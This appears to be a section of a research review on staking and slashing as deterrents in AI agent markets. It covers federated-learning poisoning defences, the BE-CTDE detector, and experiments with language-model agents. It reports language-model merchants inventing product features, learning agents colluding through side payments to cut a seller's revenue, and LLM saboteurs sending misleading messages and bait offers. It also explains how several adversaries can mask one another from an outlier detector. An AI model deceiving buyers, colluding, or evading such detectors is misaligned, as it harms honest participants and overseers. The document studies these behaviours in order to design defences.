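This differs from slashing as defined earlier, because a low score does not prove misconduct. Numerai notes that random predictions sometimes score well by luck. Honest predictions can also score badly, and they then lose as much of the stake as careless ones. The rules therefore reward participants whose scores are positive on average over many rounds. Staking in many rounds requires capital, because up to 64 rounds overlap and staking 1 token in each ties up 64 tokens. Participants can avoid this risk by submitting predictions without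 a stake, which Numerai scores the same way but gives no weight in its trading.

Numerai destroys the tokens that participants lose instead of keeping them. However, it caps the supply at 11 million and holds tokens in its own treasury, so destroying other people's tokens could slightly raise the value of its own. Numerai also calculates the scores. The smart contract checks that each settlement matches the results Numerai posted, but it can't check whether those results are right.

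The asymmetric limits might also reward recklessness. A model whose number is equally likely to be +2 or −2 would gain 200% of its stake or lose 100%, so it would gain 50% on average without any skill. This matters only if the numbers often fall below −1.

*What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* describes Numerai's earlier rules, under which a single stake covered 24 overlapping rounds. An agent could lose up to 5% of the stake in each round, so the possible losses added up to 120% of the stake. An agent can lose the same token only once, so a deposit that backs many messages deters less than its size suggests. The current rules avoid this by requiring separate tokens for each round.

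### Later data: deposit, refund and take

*Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) presents a scheme for a public model that anyone can help train. Contributors submit examples with labels, such as a road photograph labeled "blocked", and put down a deposit with each one. The model learns from the examples as they arrive.

After a waiting period, which Harris and Waggoner suggest should be at least a week, a contributor can ask for its deposit back. The contract runs the current model on the example and pays the refund if the model's prediction matches the label. If it doesn't match, another contributor can take part of the deposit, provided that some of that contributor's own data has already passed this check.

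The scheme catches a wrong label if the model is already fairly accurate or if enough people submit corrections in time. It is less suited to unusual examples, which may be the most useful ones. Suppose a robot submits the first photograph of a flooded road and labels it "blocked", but the model was trained only on dry roads and classifies it as open. Unless others submit similar photographs within the waiting period, the robot may lose its deposit even though its label is correct. Harris and Waggoner recommend a longer wait for models that learn slowly, but this also ties up deposits for longer.

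Paying forfeited deposits to other contributors gives them a reason to look for errors, but also to cause them. A group that submits enough false labels could train the model to predict those labels, then recover its own deposits and take those of honest contributors.

Harris and Waggoner also describe a version for cases where a sponsor can provide test data. Each participant stakes 1 token and updates the model, and its payment depends on how much the update reduces the model's error on the test data. If the error falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the participant gains 0.10. If the next participant's update raises it to 0.35, that participant loses 0.05. A market scoring rule works on the same principle. Harris and Waggoner say participants gain nothing by creating false identities. The contract repeats the calculation to pay out a larger bounty, and participants drop out when they can no longer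 cover the stake.

Here the sponsor could cheat by putting wrong labels in the test data, submitting matching updates under another name and collecting the honest participants' stakes. To prevent this, the sponsor must split the data into 100 parts and commit to an encrypted fingerprint of each at the start. The contract then picks 10 parts for the sponsor to reveal, and participants can inspect these and leave if the labels look wrong. This protects well against widespread falsification but less well against small amounts. A sponsor that falsified 5 of the 100 parts would have a 58% chance that none of them was picked.

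### Recomputed results and votes

If a message contains the result of a calculation, another computer can check it by repeating the calculation. Huang and colleagues check robots' movements this way. At intervals, the system records each robot's position and observations. A verifier compares the robot's next position with where the shared policy's recommended move would have taken it. Anyone with the records can repeat this calculation. The system settles the stakes at the end of each training episode, which lasts at most 256 steps.

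The check can't show that the recorded observations were true. A signature identifies who submitted a record, and a hash identifies which version of the policy the record refers to, but neither proves that the policy produced the recommendation. In the delivery example, recalculation would catch a seller that miscalculated the fastest route from a traffic map, but it would confirm the wrong route if the seller had altered the map first.

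Honest agents can also fail this kind of check. A robot that correctly follows its policy's probabilities will sometimes make a less likely move than the recommended one. Huang and colleagues therefore treat such a difference as a sign of inconsistency rather than proof of bad intent.

Voters can judge messages that cannot be checked against an outcome or by calculation, such as a misleading summary. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a "Judicial DAO", an organisation governed through a blockchain, to resolve disputes between software agents. Its penalties could include slashing. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes the system, and acknowledges that the system needs more theoretical work on when participants would accept such rulings.

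A majority that can slash deposits can take those of anyone who disagrees with it, and it has a direct motive to do so if the voters share the proceeds. This danger is greater than in Bittensor, where a majority can redirect payments but can't confiscate deposits. Peer prediction could reward voters for examining the evidence, but it doesn't prevent a majority from coordinating.

### Why cheap identities weaken reputation

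A marketplace could publish each agent's record instead of requiring stakes. An agent that lied would get bad ratings and lose customers. This works less well when the agent can open a new account for almost nothing and leave the bad ratings behind. Opening a new account doesn't recover a forfeited deposit, however, and the new account needs another deposit before it can send anything.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between honest work and theft. Clients entrust the agent with a volume of business, v, which grows with its rating and the length of its track record. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of what clients have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. If the market requires a stake, the agent deposits a fraction k of v and loses it if it steals.

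Reputation has two opposite effects in this model. It brings future business that the agent would lose by stealing, but it also increases the amount available to steal. When reputations change very slowly, the comparison is simple. For each unit of business, stealing brings in

θ − k

once, where θ is the fraction that the agent can take. Honest work is worth

(f − a × k) / (1 − γ)

over all future periods, where f is the fee, a is the cost of locking up one token for one period, and γ is the discount factor. With θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, a = 0.03 and γ = 0.9, which are among the values that Gatta and colleagues use, this gives:

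| Stake as a share of business | Gain from stealing, per unit | Value of honest work, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.51 |

A thief also pays 0.05 to re-enter the market and starts again with very little business. Without a stake, an agent still gains from stealing once its business exceeds about 45% of the maximum, so the most trusted agents steal while those with modest reputations stay honest.

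A stake of 10% is enough to stop this, because even the busiest agent would gain only 0.03 before paying to re-enter. At 20%, a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. Deterring an agent that cared only about the current period would take a stake of about 61%, so the prospect of losing future business still provides much of the deterrence at lower stakes.

This simple version assumes that a new identity never gains more business than it starts with, which exaggerates the punishment. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, allowing reputations to recover. The simple formula was accurate when reputations changed by about 0.1% per period but less accurate the faster they changed. Larger stakes generally reduced the range of reputations at which stealing was the best choice.

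In the model, forcing a thief to start again under a new identity generally deterred theft better than letting it keep the old one with a lower rating. This is because one theft counts as only one bad review against the old account's long track record. Failing to link misconduct firmly to an account may therefore be a bigger problem than making it easy for agents to create new identities.

Stakes also have drawbacks in the model. If locking up tokens is expensive enough, raising the stake can make stealing relatively more tempting for the busiest agents, though in the model's simple version a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief. Honest agents also put less effort into their work as the stake rises, because each unit of business earns them less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

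The model assumes that the market catches every thief (pD = 1) and never slashes an honest agent (pH = 0). If only half of all thefts led to slashing, a 10% stake would no longer deter agents with more than about 56% of the maximum business, even if every thief still lost its reputation. Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real markets.

There is little field evidence that stakes improve behaviour. Based on 18,101 observations in 80 subnets, Do reports that Bittensor miners with a stake scored 15.4 times as high as those without. As with Lui and Sun's correlations, the stakes could be a result of the scores, and Do notes that the comparison doesn't establish causation.

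A stake also does little against several accounts that support one another. If one firm controls three robots that all report a blocked road, it has to make three deposits, but a check based on agreement may flag the one honest robot that says the road is open. The extra accounts both lower pD and raise pH. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis.

### What ERC-8004 records

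ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives software agents public identities and records. Gatta and colleagues describe its three registries.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a unique token linked to a description of its services, and records which blockchain address controls the token. Clients can therefore recognize an account they have dealt with before, but they can't tell which person or company owns it or whether that owner has abandoned other accounts.

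The Reputation Registry stores public feedback from clients. The standard doesn't set a single formula for turning this feedback into a score, so two marketplaces may rate the same agent differently. A public record doesn't prove that a review is honest, because an owner with many accounts could use them to hire and praise their own agent.

The Validation Registry stores additional evidence, such as a cryptographic proof or an attestation from secure hardware. These can be strong evidence that a program ran correctly but, like recomputing a result, they don't show that its inputs were true.

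None of this by itself puts an agent's money at risk, but a market could use the validation records to decide when to slash a stake. ERC-8183, a related proposal from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. This protects the client's money but depends on the evaluator being honest.

### Agents with more to gain outside the system

In the one-round condition, g includes everything an agent gains by lying, whether or not the gain is in tokens. An operator usually can't observe this total gain. Suppose a false report about Mill Lane would make a rival firm miss a delivery and lose a contract to the red robot's owner, who values it at 500 tokens. With the detector from the first example and a reward of 2 tokens, deterring the lie would take a stake of about 1,109 tokens.

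Honest robots would have to deposit the same amount to earn the same 2 tokens, so their break-even false-flag rate would fall to 0.18%. At a false-flag rate of 5%, an honest robot would lose about 54 tokens per report on average, so none would take part. Raising the reward to a tenth of the stake would solve this, but the buyer would then pay about 100 tokens for news that previously cost 2. Large stakes therefore require either a very accurate detector or very valuable messages.

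Sending one lie to many receivers can have a similar effect. If the sender gains 0.1 tokens from each robot it misleads, a stake that deters only total gains below 0.495 tokens stops it from lying to four robots but not to five. A separate stake for each receiver, or one that grows with the amount of business as in the model of Gatta and colleagues, prevents this as long as the gain per receiver stays small.

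Numerai's fund manages about $700 million, so a hypothetical attacker who changed its trades could earn a great deal by betting against them elsewhere. The attacker would need enough stake to influence a prediction that also combines many other participants' models, and could lose all of that stake. But Numerai's rules can't limit what the attacker earns in the stock market.

An agent that wants to cause damage may not value tokens at all. The attackers in Huang and colleagues' experiments were of this kind and followed fixed disruptive behaviours, so the results don't show whether stakes deter anyone. For such an agent, the stake only sets a price on each false message. In the first example, that price averages 0.45 tokens, and an attacker with enough money can keep paying it.

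Operators can also reduce the gain from lying instead of raising the stake. A single lie is less useful if agents wait for a second report, as some of Van Calck and colleagues' robots did, but this fails if both reports come from the same owner.

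## What happened when slashing was built into agents' training?

When agents with different owners train one shared policy, a stake can be useful even if it deters no misbehaviour, because the system can slash an agent that misbehaves and then give it less influence over what the group learns. Huang and colleagues built this into BE-CTDE (blockchain-enabled centralised training and decentralised execution), the system for which they derived the deterrence condition. Agents in BE-CTDE act separately but learn from pooled experience.

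### One training episode in BE-CTDE

The agents move across a grid, each towards its own goal. An episode lasts up to 256 steps and goes as follows:

1. Movement. Honest agents follow the shared policy, and adversaries ignore it.
2. Comparison. Every 32 steps, the system works out which cell the policy's most probable feasible move would have led to. It then measures the distance from there to the cell the agent actually entered. An agent that stands still when it should have moved is off by 1, and one that moves in the opposite direction is off by 2.
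3. Flagging. At the end of the episode, the detector adds up each agent's deviations, at most eight of them, and flags any agent whose total is far above the group's average.
4. Settlement. Each flagged agent loses its stake of 1 token. The others get their stakes back with a reward of 0.1 tokens. The system either burns the forfeited stakes, which means destroying them, or shares some or all of them equally among the unflagged agents.
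5. Learning. The system updates the shared policy, weighting what each agent contributes by its token balance.

Suppose eight agents hold 10 tokens each, so each has a weight of 12.5%, and the detector flags two of them. If the system burns the forfeited stakes, the other six gain 0.1 tokens each. If it shares the stakes among those six, they split 2 more tokens and gain 0.43 each in total, which leaves each flagged agent with a weight of 11.2% and each of the others with 12.9%. One episode changes the weights little, but Huang and colleagues trained their agents for 1,838 episodes. Bittensor also gives more weight to participants with more stake, but anyone can buy stake there.

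An agent whose balance falls below a set minimum permanently loses its influence on training, but it stays on the grid and can still get in the way.

### Why adversaries hide one another

The detector flags an agent if its total deviation exceeds

τ = μ + kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals for all agents still in training. The sensitivity k was 1.5 in the experiments. Because the mean and standard deviation include the adversaries, every additional adversary raises the standard for all of them.

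Suppose each honest agent has a total of 2 because its moves differ slightly from the most probable ones. Each adversary stands still at all eight checks when it should have moved, so its total is 8.

| Adversaries among 8 agents | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Adversaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.98 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 2.90 | 8.6 | 0 |
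| 5 | 5.75 | 2.90 | 10.1 | 0 |

The third adversary protects all three from detection. If they deviated by different amounts, the detector could still catch the worst one or two, but never all three.

Huang and colleagues prove a general limit. Suppose the detector flags F of n agents. Each of these is more than kσ above the mean, so together they are above it by some amount a, which is larger than Fkσ. The other n − F agents must be below the mean by the same total. Squared deviations add up to nσ² by definition, and they are smallest when the agents in each group deviate equally. This gives

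nσ² ≥ a²/F + a²/(n − F) = a²n / [F(n − F)]

Since a is larger than Fkσ, it follows that n − F > k²F, or

F < n / (1 + k²)

With 8 agents and k = 1.5, the right-hand side is 2.46, so the detector can flag at most 2 agents per episode. With 128 agents, it can flag at most 39. Flagging three of eight agents at once would require k below 1.29, and flagging five would require k below 0.77. But a lower threshold would also flag more honest agents.

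The detector can't flag anyone when three or fewer agents remain. For example, if a group starts with five adversaries and three honest agents, and correct flags remove four adversaries while a false flag removes one honest agent, three agents remain and the detector can't flag the last adversary.

### When a slashed agent runs out of tokens

Although the detector misses many adversaries, repeated slashing can still remove them. Huang and colleagues prove that an adversary leaves training within a finite number of episodes on average if its probability of a flag always stays above

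b_max / (s + b_max)

where s is the stake and b_max is the most that an unflagged agent can gain in one episode. The largest gain arises when seven agents remain and the detector flags two, so that the other five share 2 tokens. Each of them then gets 0.4 tokens on top of the reward of 0.1.

The proof uses the average change in the adversary's balance. If the flag probability is always at least p, the adversary loses at least p × s − (1 − p) × b_max per episode on average. Dividing the starting balance by this loss gives an upper limit on the average time to exclusion. The table shows this limit for an adversary that starts with 10 tokens and must leave when it can't pay the next 1-token stake.

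| Forfeited stakes | Largest gain | Flag probability must exceed | Limit in episodes if p = 0.5 | Limit in episodes if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All burned | 0.1 | 1/11 | 22 | 29 |
| Half shared | 0.3 | 3/13 | 29 | 45 |
| All shared | 0.5 | 1/3 | 40 | 100 |

Sharing makes exclusion harder to guarantee, because an adversary that escapes a flag gets a share too.

The theorem requires the flag probability to stay above the threshold in every situation that can arise before exclusion. With five adversaries among eight agents, the detector can flag at most two of the five at once, or 2/5. Huang and colleagues note that this is barely above 1/3 but conclude that exclusion is attainable even with full sharing. However, once two adversaries have left, the detector can flag only one of the remaining three. At least one of those three then has a flag probability of 1/3 or less, so the guarantee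 no longer covers all of them. Slashing might still remove them, because with only one flag, an unflagged agent gains at most 0.3 tokens instead of the worst-case 0.5.

The experiments also didn't meet the theorem's condition that the minimum balance for staying in training be at least as large as the stake. The minimum was 0.1 tokens and the stake was 1 token. The theorem would still apply if agents that couldn't pay the stake had to leave, but the preprint doesn't specify whether they did. It also doesn't establish whether or when any adversary was excluded.

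### Path-finding with adversaries present

Huang and colleagues trained groups of eight agents, including three or five adversaries, on a 40-by-40 grid with obstacles. The adversaries blocked paths, occupied goal areas or moved back and forth. The researchers then tested the policies with 8, 32, 64 and 128 agents, without retraining for the larger groups. They ran 100 episodes for each combination of group size, obstacle density and share of adversaries.

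They compared BE-CTDE with SCRIMP, the path-planning method it builds on, and with BE-CTDE Lite, which flags agents but still counts them equally in training. An episode succeeds only if every honest agent reaches its goal in time. The collision rate is the number of times honest agents hit an obstacle or the edge of the grid per 100 steps by an honest agent. Both measures are needed because an agent can avoid collisions by staying still.

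The table gives the results with obstacles on 15% of the grid. Each entry shows the collision rate followed by the success rate, in percent.

| Share of adversaries | Agents in test | SCRIMP | BE-CTDE Lite | BE-CTDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 8 | 3.1 / 0 | 19.4 / 97 | 17.1 / 100 |
| 37.5% | 32 | 17.3 / 0 | 21.2 / 94 | 17.1 / 99 |
| 37.5% | 64 | 18.8 / 0 | 22.7 / 94 | 17.6 / 98 |
| 37.5% | 128 | 29.5 / 0 | 24.0 / 75 | 20.2 / 81 |
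| 62.5% | 8 | 68.6 / 0 | 29.8 / 93 | 25.6 / 99 |
| 62.5% | 32 | 82.4 / 0 | 32.9 / 94 | 27.7 / 97 |
| 62.5% | 64 | 92.6 / 0 | 37.1 / 89 | 24.0 / 95 |
| 62.5% | 128 | 92.8 / 0 | 41.7 / 75 | 35.1 / 77 |

SCRIMP failed in every episode, but most of the gap between it and BE-CTDE can't be due to slashing. Lite, which also has no slashing, succeeded in 89% to 97% of episodes with up to 32 agents. Its flags supposedly have no effect on training, so it should have done about as badly as SCRIMP. The preprint doesn't explain why Lite did so much better, and it acknowledges that the comparisons don't isolate every difference between the implementations.

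The comparison with Lite is therefore the best measure of what slashing and weighting added. BE-CTDE had fewer collisions and more successes than Lite in all 24 conditions. On average, its collision rate was 4.3 percentage points lower and its success rate 4.5 points higher. The largest difference in collision rate, 24.0% against Lite's 37.1%, was with 64 agents, most of them adversaries. In the most crowded tests, with 128 agents and obstacles on 30% of the grid, BE-CTDE succeeded in only 52% of episodes when adversaries were a minority and 38% when they were a majority, each 4 points above Lite.

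These gains are modest, and it is unclear how reliable they are. A success rate of 97% over 100 episodes has a margin of error of about 4 points. The 24 conditions also reuse the same few trained policies, so one lucky training run could have produced an advantage in many conditions at once. The preprint doesn't establish how much results would vary across training runs with different random starting points.

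### Sharing forfeited stakes or burning them

To compare sharing with burning, Huang and colleagues put adversaries in the training groups but made every agent honest in the tests. The table shows collision rates in percent, again with obstacles on 15% of the grid.

| Adversaries in training | Agents in test | All burned | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 8 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
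| 3 of 8 | 32 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 11.6 |
| 3 of 8 | 64 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| 3 of 8 | 128 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 of 8 | 8 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| 5 of 8 | 32 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| 5 of 8 | 64 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 5 of 8 | 128 | 32.3 | 29.0 | 27.5 |

Sharing everything led to fewer collisions than burning everything in all 24 conditions, and success rates improved as well. Sharing reduced collisions by an average of 5.4 percentage points after training with three adversaries and 3.8 points after training with five. Huang and colleagues suggest that sharing shifts tokens, and thus influence, to unflagged agents more quickly. The smaller gain with five adversaries fits this explanation, because at least three of the five go unflagged in every episode and receive a share.

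With eight honest agents and obstacles on 15% of the grid, an agent following even the best of these policies hit something on about one step in seven.

### What BE-CTDE doesn't test

The adversaries' behaviour was fixed, so the experiments test only whether slashing limits the influence of bad data on training, not whether it deters anyone.

Huang and colleagues assume that the coordinator can be trusted and that there are no Sybil identities or collusion. Sybil identities and collusion could be serious problems for a detector that compares each agent with the group, as in the earlier example with three identical adversaries.

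The system also leaves false messages unpunished. SCRIMP's agents exchange learned messages before choosing their moves, but the detector checks only where they go. An agent could follow every recommended move and keep its stake while misleading its neighbours in the same way as the hostile sender in the 2020 experiments.

### Slashing for harmful model updates

The closest experiments on the content of messages come from federated learning, in which participants, called clients, train a shared model without revealing their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. These changes are the messages, and a client can poison the shared model by training its copy on wrong labels.

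In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a system with 50 clients that started with 64 tokens each. In every round, the system picks 10% of the clients at random to propose updates, then averages the updates. The other clients test the averaged model on private data and vote to accept it unless the score they measure has dropped by more than 5% since the previous round.

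If the majority rejects the model, every client that proposed an update loses its stake. If the majority accepts it, the proposers keep their stakes and share any stakes that earlier proposers lost. Voters also stake tokens, and voters in the minority lose theirs to the majority. A client that can't pay its next stake has to leave permanently.

The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds. Results for the loan task, which was to predict defaults, are accuracies. Results for the chest X-ray task use a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5.

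| Malicious clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, voting and slashing | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, voting and slashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – | 0.695 | – |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The defence made little difference when 10% of clients were malicious but preserved most of the model's performance when 40% were. However, it combines slashing with a vote that blocks harmful updates, and Dong and colleagues didn't test the vote on its own. They tried stakes from 2 to 32 tokens, and the final accuracy hardly depended on the amount. This suggests that the vote provides most of the protection, although larger stakes removed malicious clients sooner.

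Larger stakes also removed honest clients sooner when many clients were malicious, because all five proposers lose their stakes after a rejection. With 40% malicious clients, an honest proposer has an 89% chance of sharing its first round with at least one malicious client. One bad update doesn't always cause a rejection, but with a stake of 32 tokens, two early rejections would leave the honest client with no tokens.

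The voting rule could also miss a gradual attack. It compares each round's model only with the previous one, so an attacker who lowered the score by 4% in each of ten rounds would reduce it by about a third without triggering a rejection.

Dong and colleagues argue that malicious voting is unprofitable. Their simulated malicious voters lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds, but every proposer in that test was honest. In the main experiments, malicious clients sent bad updates but voted honestly, so neither test combined the two attacks. FLock.io, the company where Lui and Sun work, provided funding for the study and employs one of its authors.

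In another federated-learning system, *BRFL* (2023), the stakes of five malicious clients stayed near zero while those of honest clients mostly grew. The paper attributes this to the system rarely selecting the malicious clients' updates, so the result shows that they failed to earn rewards but doesn't show that slashing stopped them.

### Slashing for false labels

*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) simulated the deposit, refund and take scheme, in which contributors forfeit deposits if the model later disagrees with their labels. One honest agent and one malicious agent started with 10,000 tokens each. The malicious agent always submitted the wrong label and was willing to make larger deposits. The tasks were to detect fake news, to tell running from cycling, and to judge whether film reviews were positive.

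The honest agent made a profit and the malicious one lost tokens on all three tasks, with each of three simple types of model. Accuracy mostly held up, but one model's accuracy fell sharply several times on the running and cycling task before recovering, so users can get bad predictions for a while even when the scheme punishes the right agent.

The conditions favoured the honest agent. It could submit data every 10 minutes on average, compared with every hour for the malicious agent, and the model had already trained on 10% of the data. The honest agent also checked the model's recent accuracy and was less likely to submit data when this was low. The simulation had only one malicious agent, so it didn't test whether a larger group could take honest agents' deposits.

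### A stake with a marginal price

No published experiment appears to combine slashing with a payment for each message's marginal value. The closest design is the version of Harris and Waggoner's scheme in which a sponsor supplies test data, because one formula sets both the payment for a useful update and the penalty for a harmful one.

As in a market scoring rule, the sponsor pays only for the total improvement. If it offers 100 tokens and the error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, contributors share 25 tokens. The other 75 stay locked in the contract forever. If the sponsor could get them back, it would have a reason to choose test data on which nobody could improve. Harris and Waggoner measured what it cost to run a simple model on Ethereum, but they didn't test how contributors would respond to the payments.

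The design also prices contributions to a single model with a known test set. A system for messages between delivery robots would need a similar measure of how much each message changed the result, and would have to calculate it before returning the stake.

### Do penalties change what language models write?

Agents that can adapt provide a more direct test of deterrence. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and could invent features to attract buyers. The penalty was a lower rating, which reduced sales, rather than the loss of a stake. The market relied on customer complaints, some of them mistaken, and never checked whether a claim was true.

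The researchers tested four models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in markets of 30 merchants over six rounds. The penalty alone barely changed how many features the merchants invented. The merchants became more honest only when a falling rating also triggered a note telling them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. When the merchants kept this note for later rounds, the share of their added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

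Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note didn't mention honesty and only merchants whose ratings fell received it. But they found that showing the note in every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording may therefore matter more than the penalty, which mainly determines when a merchant sees the note. These models also didn't train on their losses, and agents that did might learn to avoid a penalty without any note.

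The penalty rule might fix BE-CTDE's masking problem. It ignores complaints up to a level slightly above the complaint rate of the market's best-behaved sellers. Adding more liars raises the market's average complaint rate but barely changes that level, as long as honest sellers remain the largest group. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints.

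A system that slashed agents for false messages would also need a detector that works on messages. *PCM* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts a claim as proven only if records written by someone other than the agent support it. On a benchmark of 712 lies between agents, it rejected 626 and marked another 76 as unproven. PCM does not use staked tokens, and an operator would need to know how often it flags true claims before using it to slash agents.

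*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from BE-CTDE, proposes slashing people who vote on whether a language model's reasoning steps are correct. In its example, a correct vote earns 6 tokens, and a wrong vote has up to a 50% chance of losing 8, depending on the voter's reputation. On average, an honest voter who is wrong 30% of the time gains at least 3 tokens per vote, and a malicious voter who is always wrong loses 4 once their reputation is gone. By the same formula, someone who votes by coin toss still gains at least 1 token per vote on average. These payments would deter deliberate sabotage but would still reward people who vote without reading the reasoning steps.

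## Can agents use payments and messages to collude or damage the market?

Agents can damage a market even when all their messages are true and all their bids are valid, so there are no grounds for slashing their stakes. In an auction, for example, one bidder can pay another to bid less.

### Paying a rival to bid less

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, studied what happens when owners let their learning agents pay one another. Each owner first chooses a payment policy, which sets how much its agent pays each of the others after a round, depending on what everyone did. The agents then play the same game many thousands of times. Each agent learns from its net payoff, which is its payoff in the game plus the payments it receives, minus those it makes. Each owner cares only about its own agent's long-run average net payoff.

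The agents are "no-regret" learners: in the long run, they do about as well as if they had always repeated the single best action. Such an agent doesn't have to understand or accept a deal. It learns to bid zero if doing so starts to earn more than other bids. In the PIMbot experiments, one robot disrupted the others' learning with false rewards, but here the payments are real and come out of the payer's own earnings.

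Suppose a seller auctions exclusive use of a fresh traffic report every morning. Exclusive use is worth 10 tokens to the red robot and 5 to the blue one. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the red robot wins and pays 5.

Red's owner can do better with a policy in two parts. The first pays blue a tiny amount, say 0.01 tokens, whenever blue bids zero. The second requires that if red's agent ever bids anything other than 10, it pays blue more than 40 tokens. Once the agents have learned, the second part costs nothing, because red's agent always bids 10. Blue then can't win at a profit, so it does best to bid zero and collect its 0.01, and red gets every report for only that payment.

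Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works with any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. No owner can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its policy, and the seller earns nothing after the learning period. Even without payments, the seller might earn less than 5, because earlier research found that no-regret learners end up colluding somewhat in second-price auctions on their own.

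In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the result covers "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action that has done clearly worse on average than another. Without payments, red learns to bid about 5 and wins. With payments, red's owner can offer blue a fixed sum for each bid of zero, and the best sum is half of blue's value, or 2.5 tokens. Blue then bids zero three quarters of the time and up to 2.5 otherwise. If v₁ and v₂ are the higher and lower values, the owners' average gains are

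red: v₁ − v₂ + v₂² / (4v₁)

blue: v₂ / 2

| Auction | Red's owner gains | Blue's owner gains | Seller earns | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, honest bids | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second-price, with payments | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price, no payments | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| First-price, red pays blue | 5.63 | 2.50 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The last two figures in the bottom row follow from the bid distributions in the paper. Value is lost because blue, which values the report less, wins about 18% of the auctions. Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions with values in the same 2:1 ratio, and the agents' bids closely matched the prediction. If both owners choose payment policies, the outcome may differ from the bottom row, but in every equilibrium with two bidders, both owners do better than without payments and the seller earns less.

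The seller therefore loses the most. In the market of Gemp and colleagues, where the sellers are also agents, side payments between bidders could set off the same chain of bankruptcies that a lack of competition did.

Payments between agents can also be useful. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both agents learn to defect and get 1/3 each. If one owner pays the other agent slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the combined payoff rises from 2/3 to 2, and both gain. In any game with only two players, payments in equilibrium leave neither worse off, because a player who was losing from them could cancel them by paying the money back. A third player, such as the seller in an auction, cannot cancel payments between the other two.

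The proofs assume that owners know the game fully and keep their policies fixed long enough for the agents to learn, but they don't show how owners would discover such policies. Red also has to know when blue has bid zero. An operator of a first-price auction could make this harder by keeping losing bids secret, whereas a public ledger of all bids would help the colluders.

### Sabotage in a market of language models

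Agents can also damage a market through what they tell one another. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (July 2026), Ng and Shen used simulations to compare ways of protecting honest traders and then tried to break the best one.

The market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and prompted to care only about their own total. Each agent could produce one of three goods. Its total fell by 1 for each unit it produced and rose by 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. The agents bartered without tokens. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. A public ledger recorded the trades.

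Each run lasted 200 rounds. The researchers added 4 saboteurs after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and another 8 after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 agents. In the first phase, the saboteurs were simple programs that always cheated. The table shows what the average honest agent gained over the whole run.

| Mechanism | How it works | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents delegate to it | 1,556 |
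| Network rewiring | Agents cut links to cheats and request new partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator fines and suspends agents that often cheat | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can exchange messages and warnings | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents can sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
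| Judicial | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The mediator is free to use, and neither side can cheat if both delegate a trade to it. Agents used it for 58% of trades. The contracts resembled stakes because the penalty for cheating exceeded the gain, but agents often refused to sign them and breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due. With contracts, agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. A penalty can reduce honest trade as well as cheating.

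Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The result for mediation also depends on what the agents were trading. A program can ensure that both sides hand over their goods, but if the goods were reports about Mill Lane, it could not ensure that the reports were true.

In the second phase, language models played the saboteurs, and the researchers revised the saboteurs' prompt through six versions. The most damaging version combined misleading private messages with bait offers, attractive trades that the saboteur would not honour. Over 150 rounds, the saboteurs sent 1,099 misleading messages and 766 bait offers. The average honest agent gained 1,350, 13.3% less than with the simple saboteurs. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

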